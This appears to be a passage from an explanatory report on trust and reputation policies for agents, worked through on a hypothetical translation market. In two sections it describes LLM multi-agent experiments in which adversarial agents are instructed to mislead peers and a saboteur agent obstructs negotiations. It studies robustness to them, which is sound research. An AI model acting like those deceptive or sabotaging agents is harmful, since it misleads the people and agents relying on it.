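Lygizou and Kalles had found earlier that CA did better when customers came and went, and FIRE when suppliers did. This makes sense because much of the knowledge in FIRE leaves with the customers, whereas in CA it leaves with the suppliers. In the new experiment, a truster could choose either model in each round. It estimated how quickly the market was changing from its own records and its neighbours' ratings, and a small neural network learned which model worked better under those conditions. This truster performed consistently well as conditions changed. But it could only choose between these two models, and it needed many rounds of feedback, which a buyer with only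 a few jobs never gets.

### Mixed evidence in language-model agents

Language-model agents can also combine their own observations with reports. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RAPS, in which each agent uses a language model to check every message it receives. The agent records 0 for a useful message and 1 for an error or other misbehaviour, so a high value means a bad peer. The records follow the beta formula with a forgetting factor.

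An agent can also ask other agents, called witnesses, for their records of the same peer. It first checks whether a witness's estimate is too far from its own, using

|witness's average − own average| / √(witness's variance + own variance).

If the result reaches a set limit, the report fails the test and counts against the witness. Otherwise the agent adds a fraction ω of the witness's counts to its own.

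This test protects only an agent that already knows something about the peer. Suppose a translator has completed ten jobs for a buyer without a failure, and a liar claims to have seen ten failures and no successes. The test gives 7.7, and the buyer would reject the report under any sensible limit. A buyer that has never dealt with the translator gets 1.4 for both the lie and an honest report of ten successes, so it must accept both or reject both.

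Li and colleagues intend reports to adjust first-hand evidence without overwhelming it, but whether they do depends on the settings. If an agent asks the same witnesses after every message, it adds their counts again each time. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, a witness with a long record has counts totalling 10. If ω is 0.1, each such witness contributes as much per message as the agent's own observation, so three of them count three times as much. The printed rule for accepting witnesses with a good history also appears to have its inequality reversed, since it accepts those whose reports have most often failed the test.

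Li and colleagues tested the system on general-knowledge questions (MMLU) and added adversarial agents instructed to mislead the others. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Truthful and adversarial agents | Ordinary debate | RAPS without trust records | RAPS with trust records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 and 0 | 85.0 | 86.9 | 88.2 |
| 4 and 1 | 78.4 | 83.7 | 87.6 |
| 3 and 2 | 62.1 | 69.3 | 84.3 |
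| 2 and 3 | 30.7 | 33.3 | 83.0 |
| 5 and 5 | 47.7 | 53.6 | 86.3 |

The trust records made little difference among honest agents but a very large one when adversaries were in the majority. Each agent checked the messages itself instead of counting votes, so a majority of liars did not win. But with three adversaries among five agents, the system scored 83.0%, the same as a single model that worked through the questions step by step with no peers. The experiment kept or removed the trust system as a whole, so it does not show whether the witnesses' reports added anything to the agents' own checks.

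### Acting on a trust value

A good trust estimate helps an agent only if the agent acts on it. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, five agents, one of them a saboteur, negotiated deals that needed four votes to pass. Every game had at least one deal that would have satisfied all four honest agents, so they could have passed it without the saboteur. When the agents had trust scores but no instructions for using them, 47% to 64.5% of games still ended without agreement.

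To find out whether the scores or their use was at fault, the researchers gave agents with instructions the scores that agents without instructions had formed. The table shows the agreement rates for Grok-4.1-Fast in a group with one hard bargainer and three more flexible agents. Without any scores, the rate was 45.5%.

| How agents scored one another | Scores without instructions | Same scores with instructions |
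| --- | --- | --- |
| Beta formula, from counts the model reported | 35.5% | 66.0% |
| Fixed list of five measures | 37.0% | 65.0% |
| The model's own criteria | 45.0% | 61.5% |

Since the scores were the same, the gain came from how the agents used them. There was no gain when every score was fixed at 0.5 and so carried no information. The rate was then 49.0% with the same instructions.

The result did not hold with two hard bargainers, where the gains of 3.5 to 8 points were too small to distinguish from chance. Gemini-2.5-Flash identified the saboteur very reliably when it chose its own criteria, but these instructions did not clearly improve its agreement rate over scores alone.

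The agents' written reasoning suggests one cause. Some honest agents expected the saboteur to vote against a deal, concluded that the deal was lost, and voted against it themselves. Others rejected good offers from proposers they trusted because they thought it was too early to settle. The translation buyer has an easier task because it only has to compare a trust value with its decision threshold. A negotiator needs a more complicated rule that also accounts for how the others will vote.

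### The policies compared

The table compares the four sources and the single-failure rule. Costs refer to the translation market.

| Policy | Evidence needed | Speed with strangers | Cost | Robustness to lies | Response to changed behaviour | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial value only | A base rate for strangers | Immediate | 0.08 per unsupervised deal | No reports to fake, but cheats can return under new names | None | Keeps using poor peers |
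| Own experience | About ten dealings with each peer | Slow, about 19 trial jobs to settle on a peer | 1.67 for each poor peer, if dropped at the first failure | High, though a peer can behave well at first and cheat later | Good if old evidence fades | Drops good peers after bad luck and gets no warning from others |
| Advice | Advisers that know the peer, and a record of their accuracy | Fast | The price of each report | Moderate, weak against selective lies | Depends on how recently the adviser dealt with the peer | Several advisers repeat one source |
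| Public reputation | Many independent ratings | Immediate | Almost nothing to read | Low where identities are cheap | Fast for busy peers, slow for others | Fake ratings or missing complaints |
| Single-failure rule | One failure | No help until the first failure | Loses a good peer every 50 jobs on average | One false complaint is enough if it counts reports | Immediate | Excludes good peers for accidents |

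The single-failure rule belongs in a separate category, because it is a response to evidence and not a source of it.

Formulas such as EigenTrust's improve how a system combines ratings, but they do not change the main weakness in the fourth row, because a truster that cannot tell real raters from fake ones gains little from a better average.

### What another report is worth

A truster can compare the price of a report with the profit it expects from having it. Reches, Hendrix and colleagues, in *Efficiently Determining the Appropriate Mix of Personal Interaction and Reputation Information*, do this for three sources: trying the peer, asking another agent and consulting a central reputation system. When a truster is choosing between its current favourite and one alternative, the value of more information is roughly

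chance of switching × (alternative's reliability − favourite's reliability) × *r* × *N* − cost,

where *r* is how much more a success is worth than a failure and *N* is the number of future jobs. The full model averages this over all the reliabilities the two peers might have.

In the translation market, *r* is 5. Suppose a buyer has a translator with a reliability of 0.90 and hears of a stranger who has done ten jobs for an honest adviser. The buyer will switch only if all ten succeeded. The chance of this is 26%, and the stranger's expected reliability would then be 0.96. The adviser's report is worth 0.08 to a buyer with one job left, 1.57 with 20 jobs and 7.8 with 100. At a price of 0.50, it is worth buying if the buyer has at least seven jobs left.

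The buyer could get the same evidence by giving the stranger up to ten jobs and stopping at the first failure. On average, this costs 1.17 more than staying with its current translator, so an honest report is the better choice if it costs less than 1.17.

Reches and colleagues tested their method in a simulated business game and in a task of choosing a restaurant to supply staff meals, based on customer surveys and online reviews. The method earned significantly more than using only existing experience, and more than a fixed plan for how much information to collect from each source. But the model counts a reported success as if the truster had seen it, so it overvalues reports from agents that may lie.

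### A decision procedure

The steps below are in this order because answering an early question can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Start with the possible loss and the decision threshold that follows from it. If no available record is long enough to reach that threshold, or the truster could not survive the loss, it should first make the loss smaller through smaller jobs, review, escrow or tighter permissions.
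2. Compare the cost of a new identity with what a cheat could take under it. If the identity is cheaper, the truster should base its initial value on recent strangers and give a peer no credit for having no complaints. If the identity costs more, the base rate for the market is a reasonable start.
3. Count the remaining jobs. In the translation market, testing a stranger breaks even at about three jobs and pays well from about ten. A truster with fewer jobs should rely on advice or review. One with more should use a strict trial, then keep a peer that passes and drop it only after two failures in a row.
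4. Work out what a report is worth and, if it costs less, buy one that gives counts of successes and failures.
5. Check the raters. If the truster knows how accurate an adviser has been, it can discount or correct the report. It should count public ratings only from raters it has reason to believe are real, independent customers. If it cannot identify any, it can use the score to decide which strangers to try first, but not to raise their trust values.

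The single-failure rule applies at any step when a peer commits a breach that is very unlikely to be accidental and that nobody could have faked.

### Two buyers

Suppose one buyer needs a single document translated and another has 500 to assign one after another. Many translators they don't know are available, and either buyer can hire the reviewer from the earlier example for 0.20 a job. Both buyers ignore public ratings because anyone can post one for less than a cent. For 0.05 a report, they can ask advisers about individual translators, and each adviser has given the translator in question ten jobs.

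Without advice, the first buyer's best choice is to use a stranger under review, which earns 0.37 on average. The second buyer puts strangers through the ten-job trial under review. It then hires the first translator that passes and stops reviewing its work, until that translator fails twice in a row.

With advice, each buyer asks about one unfamiliar translator after another until it hears of one with ten successes and no failures. If the advisers are honest, this takes 3.8 reports on average. The chosen translator's expected reliability is then 0.96, so neither buyer needs a reviewer. If half the advisers praise every translator, the expected reliability is only 0.82, and both buyers go back to using reviewers, though the second does so only for the first ten jobs.

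| | One job | 500 jobs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No advice | 0.37 | About 439 |
| Honest advisers | 0.61 | About 449 |
| Half the advisers praise everyone | 0.36 | About 442 |
| A good translator from the start | 0.90 | 450 |

Honest advice raises the first buyer's profit by almost two thirds and the second buyer's by only about 2%, but the second buyer gains more in absolute terms (about 10, against 0.24). *Learning trust by experience vs Learning trust by reputation-exchange*, a set of seminar slides by Gorhe, gives the common rule of thumb of relying on experience for frequent dealings and on reputation for rare ones. The rule describes where most of the truster's evidence will come from, but a regular customer can still benefit from asking, because cheap advice can spare it many of the failures that its own trials would produce.

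The second buyer can also benefit from advisers who are no use to the first. When half of the advisers praise everyone, the first buyer does slightly better without asking them. The second still gains about 3 by asking, because its trial identifies most of the poor translators the advisers recommend. It will also find out which advisers were wrong and can stop asking them.

The first buyer loses more when translators can easily take new names. If each poor translator uses three names, a stranger under review earns this buyer 0.27 instead of 0.37. Asking for a record of ten successful jobs helps, because a translator that has just changed its name has no such record. The second buyer also has to allow for a translator that suddenly stops delivering. Under its two-failure rule, the buyer would lose 8, or about 2% of its profit.

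### Testing a policy before relying on it

Past records cover only the peers that the old policy chose, so a truster that tests a new policy on them cannot learn how a refused stranger would have performed. To test policies on past records, a truster should give a small random share of its jobs to peers it would otherwise refuse, and keep those results separate.

A simulation can fill the gap if it includes peers that behave badly in different ways. Harbers and colleagues wrote test agents for this. One always promises to help and never delivers, another trusts everyone, and a third cooperates for ten rounds and then always cheats. A translation buyer should add a peer that changes its name after each failure, a group of raters that praise one another, and advisers that lie only about the best translators. The simulation should also include good peers that sometimes fail through bad luck,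 because a policy that excludes everyone will do very well if all the peers are cheats.

The designer should then test the policy under different assumptions. The second buyer's policy without advice earns about 439 when 30% of strangers are good and about 411 when only 10% are, so a wrong guess about that share does little harm. If a policy does well only when the guess is right, a simpler one may be safer.

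Confirming a small difference between policies takes many runs. In the translation market, the profit from 100 jobs typically varies by about 20 from one run to the next. About 30 runs of each policy are enough to show that an average of 75 is better than 64, but showing that 76 is better than 75 takes several thousand. Profit is a better measure than the number of cheats detected, because a policy that avoids cheats also stops producing evidence against them, as happened in Chard and colleagues' simulations.

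After the simulations, the truster can run the new policy alongside the old one without acting on the new policy's decisions, and then let it place small jobs. A language-model agent also needs to be tested on whether it acts on its own trust values. The designer can give it the same offer from a trusted peer and a distrusted peer and see whether its answer changes.

### Why simulators disagree

Published results are a weak guide to which policy to test first, because researchers measure different things. Tests of TRAVOS measured the error in its trust values, tests of FIRE measured the benefit to customers, and the ART testbed rewarded agents for winning clients. More accurate trust values don't always lead to better choices, because an error matters only if it puts a peer on the wrong side of the threshold or changes which peer ranks highest.

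Simulation length can also reverse the ranking of policies. In the translation market, dropping a translator only after two failures in a row earns more in the long run than dropping it after the first, but less over the first 100 jobs. Simulations of 100 and 10,000 rounds would therefore favor opposite policies. The mix of peers matters too, as Parhizkar and colleagues showed when they replaced a single fixed set of suppliers with 100 random sets.

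The word "reputation" also causes confusion because its meaning varies. In Fullam and Barber's experiments it means reports from other agents, whose errors were random. On a blockchain registry it means ratings that anyone can post, whose errors can be deliberate and all in the same direction. A result that favours reputation in the experiments is therefore no evidence for relying on registry ratings.

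Folkerts (2005), in *A comparison of reputation-based trust systems*, wrote that there was no established way to compare such systems and built a shared simulator to do so. Folkerts used it to test Abdul-Rahman and Hailes's model and one by Mui, Mohtashemi and Halberstadt for accuracy, performance and resistance to deception. Folkerts also shortened the second model's memory to see whether that helped when conditions kept changing. A shared simulator removes differences in measurement, but its designer still chooses the peers, the payoffs and the rate of change. A truster should therefore give most weight to simulations whose payoffs, number of repeat dealings and cheats resemble its own.
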